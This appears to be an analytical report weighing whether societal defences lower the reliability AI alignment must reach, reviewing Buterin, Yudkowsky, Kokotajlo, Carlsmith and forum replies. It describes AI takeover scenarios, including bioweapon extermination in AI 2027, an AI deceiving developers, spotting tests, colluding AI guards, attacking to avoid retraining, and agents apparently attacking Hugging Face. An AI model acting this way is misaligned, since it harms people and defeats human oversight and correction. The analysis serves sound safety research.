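The latest adoption figures seem to count against the claim that AI diffuses slowly. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that generative AI reached 53% of adults in the surveyed countries within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also found that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business.

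Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much people use AI and for what. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The Stanford figures do not measure how much people use AI, so they do not settle the matter. The evidence from medicine is similarly unclear. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

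The wider economy still fitted Narayanan and Kapoor's account in the spring of 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the writer Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarise him as agreeing with them about the labour market, since growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. He is much more worried about biological and cyber risks.

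But average adoption may be the wrong measure for misalignment. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that AI companies adopt the technology first because they face little regulation and know it best. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much this automation would speed up capabilities or whether it would create severe risks. That progress brings closer the condition under which Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong. An AI system can also do harm before it is adopted. OpenAI says its agents probably carried out an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

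In their reply to Thompson, which came before that attack, Narayanan and Kapoor keep their thesis but state its limits more clearly. They explain that slow diffusion supports their forecast for jobs but does not protect society from attackers, who can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. Their answer to misuse is to make defence stronger than attack. A misaligned system acting on its own would not have to wait for organisations to change either, so slow adoption would not protect society from it.

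They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They also call American policy on resilience underwhelming, and blame slow procedures and the many bodies able to block action. This weakens the case for lowering the reliability required of alignment now, because q depends on the defences that exist, and they acknowledge that governments have yet to build many of the recommended defences.

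## The view that stronger defences could stop even a superhuman system

Narayanan and Kapoor leave superintelligent AI out of their forecast. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues that even if such a system arrives, humanity could build defences it would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the chance that an alignment failure is irrecoverable (q) could stay below 1 even for the most capable AI in the world.

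### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising technology and markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, noting that the past century's gains in life expectancy far exceed the losses from its wars. But he regarded AI as a new kind of mind that might overtake human minds, and he doubted that the pursuit of profit would lead people to develop the right technologies. He wanted people to choose deliberately which technologies to develop. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

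Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, names four areas in which he wants defence to become easier relative to attack: physical, biological, cyber and informational.

Physical defence includes shelters and anti-missile systems, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is the most underrated part. He expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war, so equipment that lets a town manage without distant suppliers could save many lives and would be of little use to an attacker. Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that local laboratories can make.

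Cyber defence and informational defence differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a thief who breaks into a bank account is an attacker, so stopping him is cyber defence. People often disagree about which political claims are misleading, and informational defence helps them judge. One of Buterin's examples of informational defence is Community Notes on the social network X, which adds a correction to a post when users of differing political views approve the correction.

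Buterin matches three of these defences to ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and convincing people to trust it or to distrust one another.

He also imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters slow the virus from the start, and a software update lets pocket testers recognise it. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers detect the virus and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months. The story shows how a defence can work without everyone's cooperation. However, a misaligned AI could take the filters into account when choosing its weapon.

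### Why Buterin wants decentralised defences

Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest. He also thinks that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He cites Covid-19, saying that research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first claim remains disputed.

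If a government built a surveillance system to find every potential attacker, a misaligned AI that broke into the system could use it against the public. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, therefore prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". An air filter, for example, protects the people in a building without anyone having to identify the attacker, and an AI that took control of one filter would gain very little.

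Decentralised defences are harder to pay for, however. Someone who installs a filter also protects visitors who paid nothing, so private buyers will tend to install too few. Buterin acknowledges that many open projects lack a business model. In the January essay he proposes "deep funding", in which human jurors compare a small sample of projects and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest. He would also consider holding owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every hospital and data centre a reason to improve its security, but some might still lack the money to do so.

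Buterin was still pursuing the same aim in 2026. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Buterin's most detailed argument about superhuman AI responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, follows some months behind. One model lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, and the next triples the pace. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems progress from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at every task. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely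 year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain pauses to make its AI safer. In the "race" ending, it continues because it fears losing to China. Kokotajlo (2025) explains in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and that its misaligned AI wins the trust of business and political leaders.

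In the scenario Buterin quotes from, an AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world. For about three months it expands around the human population, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. When people get in its way, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. These silently infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

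### Defences that improve along with the AI

Buterin's central objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous economic and destructive power but hardly changes everyone else's ability to defend themselves. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and a civilisation with that much biological knowledge should also be much better at stopping infections. Buterin estimates that air treatment, rapid testing and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne disease by ten to twenty times. He adds that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

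Buterin's argument exposes a gap in the scenario only if somebody other than Consensus-1 controls the new technology. The leading AI could be good enough at biology to cure cancer while a city's health department still couldn't design a vaccine without its help. His argument therefore depends on a second AI that is nearly as capable as the leader and willing to help people against it.

A second AI could plausibly be close behind the leading one. At the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, and AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. It is harder to say whether the second AI would be on humanity's side, and Kokotajlo doubts it would.

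Buterin's argument also depends on defences being deployed quickly. He agrees that this would be unrealistic for many of his countermeasures in today's world, but assumes it because *AI 2027* assumes rapid technological progress. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than it does in the scenario, and says that his arguments become stronger the later it arrives. He therefore gives good reason to doubt that the leading AI would win as easily as it does in the scenario, but no evidence that adequate defences will exist in time.

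### The "knob"

In the race ending, q is effectively 1, so human survival depends entirely on whether the leading AI is aligned. Buterin replies that people can change that AI's ability to eliminate everyone else, which he calls a "knob".

Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on the world as well as the AI. The same system might be able to disempower humanity when most software is insecure and most indoor air is unfiltered, but not after people have fixed both. Stronger defences would therefore lower the reliability that alignment must reach, even for the most dangerous system, because people could survive some of its failures.

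He was less hopeful in 2023. He doubted that people using tools by hand could compete with an AI that thought a thousand times faster. He also thought a balance between many independent AIs would be unstable, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. His long-term answer was to join people and AI more closely through brain-computer interfaces, which was still his goal in January 2025. But in July his argument relied much more on others keeping up with the leading AI, and he did not explain why such a balance would now be more stable.

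### Three preconditions

Buterin says his countermeasures would succeed only under three conditions. These conditions matter most for the collective measures needed to save more than a small group of hobbyists.

The first condition is that local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security and are not all controlled by the leading AI. Buterin thinks this condition may or may not hold. Some countries already have local police forces, while others have strong national command structures. Governments could all buy their security systems from one company, or choose open-source technology and develop it locally. Even locally owned systems could fail together if every city ran the same AI model.

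The second condition is that the leading AI cannot hack everyone's defences and disable them at once. Buterin is more optimistic about this than most security experts, because he expects defenders with advanced AI to find the flaws in critical software before releasing it. His condition is less demanding than perfect security. If an AI broke into one city's systems on Monday and another's on Thursday, the second city would have three days to disconnect its equipment, as long as someone noticed the first attack.

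The third condition is that the leading AI does not control what people hear and read so completely that nobody tries to build defences. Buterin hopes for a more fragmented internet and for personal AI systems that run on people's own devices, act in their owners' interests and warn them about attempts at manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours. If there isn't time to equip everyone, he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

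This third condition seems the hardest to meet. An attacker can measure whether a message persuaded someone, but a defender has to judge whether it misled them, and there may be no agreed answer to check against. Defences against manipulation have also tended to arrive late. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He had not yet read Buterin's essay and was addressing the general hope that defensive AI would stay ahead.

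Buterin's argument works only if all three conditions hold. If each independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 51%. Even if the defences always worked under those conditions, q would be about 0.49, which would roughly double the leading AI's permitted chance of alignment failure. To bring q down to 0.1, each condition would need about a 97% chance of holding. These figures are illustrative. If the conditions tended to hold or fail together, the chance that all three held would be higher than 51%, up to 80%.

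### Would the risk of failure deter an attack?

Buterin thinks that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. He does not expect the defences to guarantee a human victory, and he says that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

Whether this works depends on what the AI would gain by not attacking. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and not attacking is worth v. If the AI maximises expected value, it attacks when its chance of success is greater than v.

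An AI with modest objectives might get 95% as much value from working for people as from a successful attack. A 10% chance of failure would deter it, because attacking would then be worth only 90% as much on average. An AI that seeks as much computing power as possible might expect people to allow it only 1% of what it could seize. Even if defences would defeat 98 attacks in 100, this AI would still do better by attacking, because it would gain 2% on average. Deterrence therefore depends partly on the AI's objectives, which developers have failed to control in a misaligned system.

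Buterin's argument also depends on a failed attack leaving the AI worse off. If half of humanity survived but could neither shut the AI down nor take anything from it, the AI could try again. By mid-2030 in the race ending, Consensus-1 has a great deal to lose, but people may have few ways to take any of it away. For the argument to hold, defenders must be able to strike back or cut off the AI's resources, as well as survive.

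A misaligned AI may choose to wait rather than attack immediately if it expects to become stronger relative to the defences, so deterrence lasts only as long as the defences keep up. But waiting is worth much less to the AI if it expects developers to discover its misalignment and retrain it soon, and it may then attack despite poor odds. The prospect of iterative correction could therefore weaken deterrence.

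People could instead offer the AI something in return for its cooperation. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China's AI is superintelligent and misaligned, and the United States gives it resources in deep space in exchange for cooperating. A bargain like this raises v. The terms favour the Americans because their own AI is more capable and has more computing power. Buterin, however, is concerned with the case where the strongest AI is misaligned. People would then have to convince the AI that they would keep their promises, and could do little if it broke its own.

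The AI must also know how strong the defences are. If it underestimated them, it might attack and fail, which could still kill a great many people. But the more defenders reveal to convince the AI that an attack would fail, the more an attacker learns about how to get past the defences.

Even successful deterrence might not prevent takeover. In the race ending, Consensus-1 already controls the world before it releases the biological weapons. If the risk of failure deterred it from killing people, they would still have lost control of their future. To lower the chance of takeover as well as extinction, the defences would have to discourage the earlier steps of gaining trust and taking over industry, which might never look like an attack.

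### The danger of a single aligned hegemon

Many people who fear misaligned AI hope that a responsible developer will build an aligned superintelligence first and use its lead to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. Buterin thinks this could make people less safe, because nobody else would have the means to resist the leading AI if it later became misaligned. He considers this especially dangerous if the AI is closely tied to the military. He expects political pressure to create such ties, which would make many alignment methods less likely to work.

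Such a system would have to remain aligned for as long as it was in charge. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming misaligned, through an update or a change in its circumstances, and q was 1, the risk over a century would be about 9.5%. Buterin objects that *AI 2027* does not explain how humanity would ever stop depending on the continued alignment of a single mind, even in the ending where OpenBrain slows down.

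He also has political objections. In 2023 he ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would prefer a monopoly on advanced AI by one organisation or a ten-year delay for everyone. A majority chose the delay in every poll. The respondents were not a representative sample, and their answers show whom they trust rather than which course is safer.

Buterin wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough that no one gets far enough ahead to become a hegemon. He warns against treating open-source AI as simply bad, but says that releasing a model openly does not make it good to speed up the most advanced AI. He also warns against American companies racing to beat China. Wider access to AI, however, gives more people the chance to misuse it or to build a misaligned system. An aligned hegemon could prevent some of those failures, whereas Buterin's defences would have to withstand them.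 He does not estimate whether the risk from wider access is greater than the risk from a hegemon.

### Slower AI and alignment are still needed

In the July essay, Buterin argues for defence but still considers alignment research good, except where it ends up making AI more capable. He also supports rules that make AI companies more transparent, and would rather superintelligent AI arrived in ten years than three, and in thirty rather than ten. He calls his arguments speculative and advises against acting as if they were nearly certain.

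Buterin had already accepted the need for restrictions in January. AI safety researchers had made the criticism he found most compelling, that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon for the defences he wanted. In reply, he proposed legal liability for harm caused by AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would authorise all chips or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its military, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

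The pause could also make a failure easier to survive. Buterin thinks a ten- to hundredfold cut in computing power could decide whether a runaway AI wins a fast conflict with humans. He nevertheless calls both liability and the pause temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. Both measures would give people time to build lasting defences.

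Many of those defences would rely on aligned AI. The defensive systems could be less capable than the leading one, and so perhaps easier to align, but they might share its flaw if developers trained them in much the same way. Suppose that if the leading system were misaligned, there would be an 80% chance that the defensive systems were too, and that people could not resist the leading system without aligned defensive ones. Then q would be at least 0.8, and the leading system's permitted chance of failure would rise by no more than a quarter.

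## The view that alignment gets one critical try

Buterin's argument requires people to survive an attack by the world's most capable AI system, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they would not. He argues that developers must align such a system on the first try, before they can see whether their methods work on it, because a failure would kill everyone. He made this argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). He returned to the subject in a 2025 book with Nate Soares and in his 2026 essay on irretrievability.

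### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky starts by claiming that a highly intelligent system with internet access, or any channel of similar capacity, could gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. In his example, the system e-mails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. They assemble into microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as the least such a system could do, since a more intelligent one might use a method that people could not foresee.

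Nobody has built such machines, and the case that they are possible is theoretical, but Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on them. MIRI's edition of the list also includes the broader claim that a powerful AI will search through options that people never consider. Air filters and secure software block the routes that defenders know about. If a superhuman system can usually find another route, then q, the chance that an alignment failure is irrecoverable, stays close to 1 whatever the defenders build.

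With q close to 1, developers get no second attempt. Yudkowsky accepts that they can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody can learn from a failure that has killed everyone. He thinks most of the danger comes from this. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, he would expect them to find out within a century which ideas worked. Developers also face a deadline, because others are trying to build the same technology. He thinks the threat would still be grave if people had unlimited time for one attempt, or unlimited attempts before the deadline.

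Yudkowsky argues that a cautious company would not prevent the critical try by building only weak systems, because somebody else would then build a strong one. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He therefore thinks that the first developers must use their AI for a "pivotal" act, one drastic enough to stop everyone else. He also thinks that any system able to do this would be able to kill everyone. His example of a pivotal act is using AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he does not recommend this.

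In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as lc disputes this step. Training a leading model now takes far more computing power than it did in 2022, and lc thinks governments could hold back development for more than two years if they were serious about it. Weak systems could also reduce the danger without any single drastic act, for example by speeding up alignment research or demonstrating the risks to legislators. Yudkowsky allows for delay in his list, but he writes that the deadline would disappear only if hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. A few extra years would still matter a great deal to anyone hoping to build defences or learn from weaker systems.

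Developers train a system partly by observing what it does and correcting it. They can't do this with actions that would kill them, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Researchers call such a change of conditions a distributional shift.

Some alignment problems may never appear in safe conditions. For example, a system may deceive its developers by deliberately looking better aligned than it is. Nobody has counted the alignment problems, but Yudkowsky reasons that if we know nothing else, we should guess that this deception arises about halfway through the order in which they appear. About half of them would then appear only after systems had begun to deceive people.

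Developers can try to trigger problems early that would otherwise appear later, as Anthropic does in its audits. Yudkowsky agrees that this could help, but only if developers foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the laboratory, and find repairs that still work when the real problems arise. If they met the first two conditions but the repairs then failed, p, the chance of an alignment failure, would not fall.

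### What a very low bar implies for resilience

Yudkowsky is pessimistic even though he does not ask for near-perfect safety. He would accept almost even odds of more than a billion deaths, and he says he would count alignment as solved if anyone at all survived. He also thinks alignment is possible. If people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

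He also expects that developers who could reduce the risk of killing everyone from near-certainty could get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. On this view, nearly all the difficulty is in finding a method that works at all.

If Yudkowsky is right, resilience saves developers very little work, even when it lowers the reliability that alignment must reach. Suppose society will accept a 5% risk of irrecoverable catastrophe from one superhuman system, and q is the chance that an alignment failure causes such a catastrophe. If q is 1, the system's chance of alignment failure can be at most 5%. If defences reduce q to 0.1, that limit rises to 50%. Yudkowsky thinks meeting the 50% limit would take almost as much work as meeting the 5% limit, and that present methods would meet neither.

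The defences would still be worth having, because even with p at 100%, a q of 10% would mean that humanity recovered nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky's case against relying on resilience therefore depends on his claim that nothing would lower q for a superhuman system. Better protection against weak systems doesn't affect his case, since the failure he fears comes later.

His low bar also makes sense only for a system that ends the danger. If three successive systems each had a 50% chance of causing irrecoverable disaster, humanity would avoid disaster only 12.5% of the time. A developer who accepted such odds without stopping others from taking the same risk would gain very little.

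### Before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the time before a system can kill everyone and the time after. Developers can experiment during the first period, because a misaligned system can't yet defeat them or stop them from changing its goals. Once a misaligned system could defeat them, they need methods that already work, and they can test those methods only beforehand. The same would be true if AI improved slowly, since developers still couldn't return to the first period.

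Yudkowsky's 2026 essay points out that you can't find out whether someone will look after a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a thief can work out which sum is worth stealing. The small sum makes the test safe but also unrealistic. Similarly, an AI that knows it cannot yet win has a reason to behave well whether or not it is aligned.

Defences against weak systems make the earlier period safer, so people can run more experiments and survive more mistakes. If Buterin is right, stronger defences could also postpone the point at which failure stops being survivable, so researchers could study more capable systems before then. That would weaken the before-and-after argument to the extent that researchers can learn about the next systems from those ones. There would still be a first critical try unless the defences could keep pace indefinitely.

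Reactions to the book were mixed even among people who worry about AI. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the book's first two parts were the best explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience. But he said it left out counterarguments he considers critical. The company Mechanize was harsher, writing in an essay discussed on LessWrong under the title *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that the book is closer to an extended metaphor than an argument and contains no theory that data could refute.

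Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and others had made a similar case in August 2025 in *The Problem*, which concludes that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence. A commenter asked whether having three years to work with near-human systems first would change that conclusion. A before-and-after distinction is not enough to answer this, because it shows that the final test comes too late to learn from but not how much researchers could learn in those three years.

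### Three failures that nobody could undo

On 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability*, which compares AI alignment with two space missions and a war. One of the missions is Viking 1, a Mars lander that was lost because of a software update. Its engineers had designed it to accept updates because nobody could go to Mars to repair it. Yudkowsky compares this remedy to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but do not make it weightless. The updates allowed many repairs, but engineers still could not reach the lander, so they could not fix a fault in the update system itself. Developers' ability to shut down or retrain an AI system is the same kind of remedy, as is a society's ability to restore its power and communications.

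The Mars Observer mission failed in a different way. NASA launched the probe in September 1992, after about eight years of work and at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve and collected in the feed lines, where they exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, excellent knowledge of the physics and vacuum chambers for testing equipment, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Yudkowsky distinguishes between knowing enough to get a probe almost to Mars, as NASA did, and succeeding.

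His wartime example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders thought the Ardennes forests would delay a German attack for at least three days, and more probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army, protected by its air force, came through faster than that, and France fell. Some of the lessons the French had learned from the First World War were wrong for the Second.

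Yudkowsky then imagines a French official who denies that the country has only one try at defending itself. The official argues that France can lose a soldier without losing the war, and that the Germans will arrive one battalion at a time, so the army will have many chances to learn. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy of composition", an inference from the parts to the whole. France may survive any one skirmish, but it won't survive the war if enough of them go badly. He criticizes people on the same grounds when they point out that developers can make many small, recoverable mistakes with AI. In his view, a developer might fix a thousand chatbots and still have only one chance with the first system able to kill everyone.

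He thinks the comparison with space probes makes AI developers look better prepared than they are. The step from a weak AI to a superintelligent one would be larger than the step from NASA's vacuum chamber to space, and developers understand the inside of an AI system far less well than NASA understood a fuel line. He also argues that competent engineers know which projects to refuse. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that confers immortality would decline, because careful checking can't make up for having no theory of how such a virus would work.

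### How far the analogies hold

Yudkowsky chose three failures, so his examples can show that a project with no second attempt may fail despite great care, but not how often such projects fail. Viking 1 was also a partial success, since it landed on Mars in its only attempt and worked for six years before the update that ended its mission. Each disaster was irrecoverable only for its own mission. NASA could try again, and its Mars Global Surveyor, launched in 1996, carried copies of several instruments lost with Mars Observer. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the mission was a single attempt for the people who had staked their careers on it, but not for humanity.

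A commenter who relies on military historians disputes Yudkowsky's account of the Maginot Line. The commenter says the French built it to push the German army into Belgium, where their own army could meet it in one decisive battle. The fortifications did this, but the French army then lost the battle. Both sides accept that the French command had dismissed war games that pointed to the weakness. The correction doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it changes the lesson for defenders, which is now that a barrier can work as planned and still fail to protect a country that has misjudged what its enemy will do next.

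France also recovered, which Yudkowsky's joke about returning to a saved game in 1929 leaves out. Allied armies liberated most of it in 1944, which they could do because Germany had not defeated them. Whether an AI takeover would leave anyone able to do the same depends on what sort of advantage the AI has and who shares it. If the AI had disempowered all of humanity, no undefeated allies would remain to reverse the takeover.

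Another commenter observed that Germany also had only one try at invading France in 1940, and its plan worked. Having only one try therefore doesn't make success unlikely unless something else makes the task hard, such as poor understanding or practice that differs too much from the real thing. A misaligned AI might likewise have to attempt a takeover without rehearsing one in the real world. Other commenters doubted that this would protect people for long, because an AI whose first attempt went unnoticed could try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. People would benefit from the AI's failures only if they detected them and acted on what they found.

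A further objection was that "one-shot" adds nothing to "irreversible", because extinction is always irreversible and so every threat of extinction would be a one-shot problem. The most useful reply was that a try is critical if a failed attempt would itself probably rule out another. Suppose astronomers see a dangerous asteroid ten years ahead. If a mission to deflect it fails, engineers may have time to send another, so the mission is not a critical try even though the asteroid sets a deadline. Relying on a shield that they can test only when the asteroid arrives would be a critical try. Releasing a superintelligent system is like relying on the shield, since the system itself could stop people from trying again.

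One commenter proposed replacing the vocabulary with that of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems on course. In those terms, a situation becomes irrecoverable when it goes wrong faster than anyone can correct it. Viking's controllers lost their only means of correction, Mars Observer's did not see the fault developing, and the French misjudged how fast the attack would come and how fast they could respond. On this view, defenders can try to slow an AI's progress, notice trouble sooner or respond faster, and each of these could lower q. But control theory deals mostly with faults and disturbances that don't plan against the controller, whereas a misaligned AI might begin by disabling the systems meant to detect it.

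### Whether practice can come close enough

The first moon landing, in July 1969, shows that a critical try can succeed without perfect foresight if the rehearsals are realistic and the people involved can correct small errors during the attempt. Apollo 8 had already orbited the Moon, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had taken a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. The Apollo 11 crew therefore had only the last part of the descent to do for the first time. They met computer alarms and a field of boulders, but they had enough fuel and skill to deal with them.

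According to a former aerospace engineer in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, about half of the early CubeSats, small satellites that universities often build, either never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%. The engineer attributes much of this drop to serious companies launching many copies of the same design, and to beginners buying parts that had already flown. Experience with earlier satellites carried over to later ones because so little changed between them.

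The dispute therefore centers on how much changes between one AI system and the next. lc argues that developers only have to get from each model to its slightly better successor, updating their methods as they go, and do not need the methods that worked on GPT-3 to work on superintelligence. lc also complains that *AGI Ruin* relies mostly on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" without Yudkowsky ever saying at what level of capability the old methods will stop working. As of April 2026, lc saw gradual improvement and no sign of the sharp jump that Yudkowsky warned about.

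This is a strong objection to any claim that weak systems teach us nothing, but small steps in capability can still produce a large change in danger. In a reply to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a commenter imagines a series of models that all seem harmless until one, only slightly better than the last, can fool the tests and tamper with the training of its successors. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that if you feared a bomb of a certain size would set fire to the atmosphere, you would not be reassured that a nuclear bomb a tenth as large had failed to do so. Gradual progress reduces the risk only if the earlier steps give some warning about the later ones.

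Kokotajlo suggests in the same discussion that "first" and "critical" should both be matters of degree. An attempt is more of a first the less it resembles earlier ones. Sending the first rocket into orbit is clearly a first, but sending new astronauts to a space station in a capsule of a proven design hardly counts as one. In this report's terms, practice that resembles the real attempt lowers p, and protection against the results of a failure lowers q. People could make the attempt less of a first with realistic tests, if they could keep the AI from recognising them as tests. They could make it less critical with monitoring, several layers of protection and rewards for AI systems that cooperate.

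An AI may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a difficulty Apollo did not face because lunar gravity is the same for a rehearsal as for a landing. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to a spacecraft whose software has a setting marked "test", which is on in every trial and off whenever astronauts are aboard. If that setting affects other parts of the program and nobody can read the code, a hundred successful trials are weak evidence that the flight will go well. Even without any intent to deceive, an AI's goals might change once thousands of copies are doing research together and encounter arguments that no test contained.

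Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, agrees that there will be critical tries, but expects earlier work with weaker AI, including hardening the world against attack, to change the chance of catastrophe substantially. The size of the change depends on how much time is available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the dangerous ones. He sees his disagreement with Yudkowsky as quantitative and says the essay gives him no reason to change his estimate. That seems right, because the three historical cases show that practice can be insufficient, but nobody has measured how well it carries over to a system that could take over the world.

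There may also be several critical tries. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to build their own successors, so the next generation could be misaligned even after people have aligned the current one. This risk would recur with each generation until one found a method that worked for all later ones. If society accepted a total risk of 1% and faced five critical tries with q at 1, each system could have at most about a 0.2% chance of failure.

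Kokotajlo's estimates are far from that. If people had a single critical try and the only obstacle was the ordinary human bias towards optimism, he would put their chance of success at about two thirds. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%. When he also accounts for commercial secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and the pressure to beat competitors, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies go ahead with their present plans. These are personal judgements, and he admits he has no good method for calculating them.

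Another commenter put much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, because it might reveal an AI's plan to take over while people could still stop it. That would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Someone replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that OpenAI would catch up.

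## The view that resilience helps until AI systems could take over

Joe Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that people may one day face an alignment failure they can't undo. But he thinks the strength of the rest of the world will affect when that happens and whether a single misaligned system would be enough to cause disaster. He argued this in a June 2024 essay on first critical tries, written while he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and has since revised parts of it.

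### When safety starts to depend on what AI systems choose

Resilience limits what an AI can do, and alignment shapes what it chooses to do. Carlsmith places the first critical try at the moment when an attempt at takeover would succeed, because from then on only alignment can prevent one. Carlsmith wants people to try to keep any single AI from ever reaching that point.

A critical try may also be easier than it looks. Carlsmith imagines scientists who want to run an experiment near a supervolcano and think there is a 10% chance that it will set off an eruption. Every way of running the experiment may be safe without the scientists knowing it. In the same way, ordinary training might produce AI systems that don't scheme against their developers. The scientists would still be reckless to go ahead, and so would a developer with similar doubts. But a high estimate of p, the chance of alignment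 failure, can reflect ignorance about AI systems as well as actual defects in them.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity. They differ in how many systems would have to take part and whether those systems would have to work together.

An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other agent. For example, it might be able to break into every important network, including those guarded by other AI systems, before anyone could respond. Resilience can prevent such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any one agent. Carlsmith considers this goal plausible, but hard to achieve if an AI can copy or improve itself very quickly. If the defences fall short, an attempt by this one agent to take over is enough to cause disaster.

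A group of agents has a coordinated advantage if its members are able to act together and would succeed if they did. Many armies have something like this within their own countries, since they could overthrow the government if enough soldiers agreed. Similarly, an AI system that guards a power company's network might let in the AI system it is supposed to keep out. People can reduce the danger by giving AI guards fewer essential jobs and by closing the channels through which agents could plan together. Disaster would follow only if every agent needed for the plan wanted to take over and joined in.

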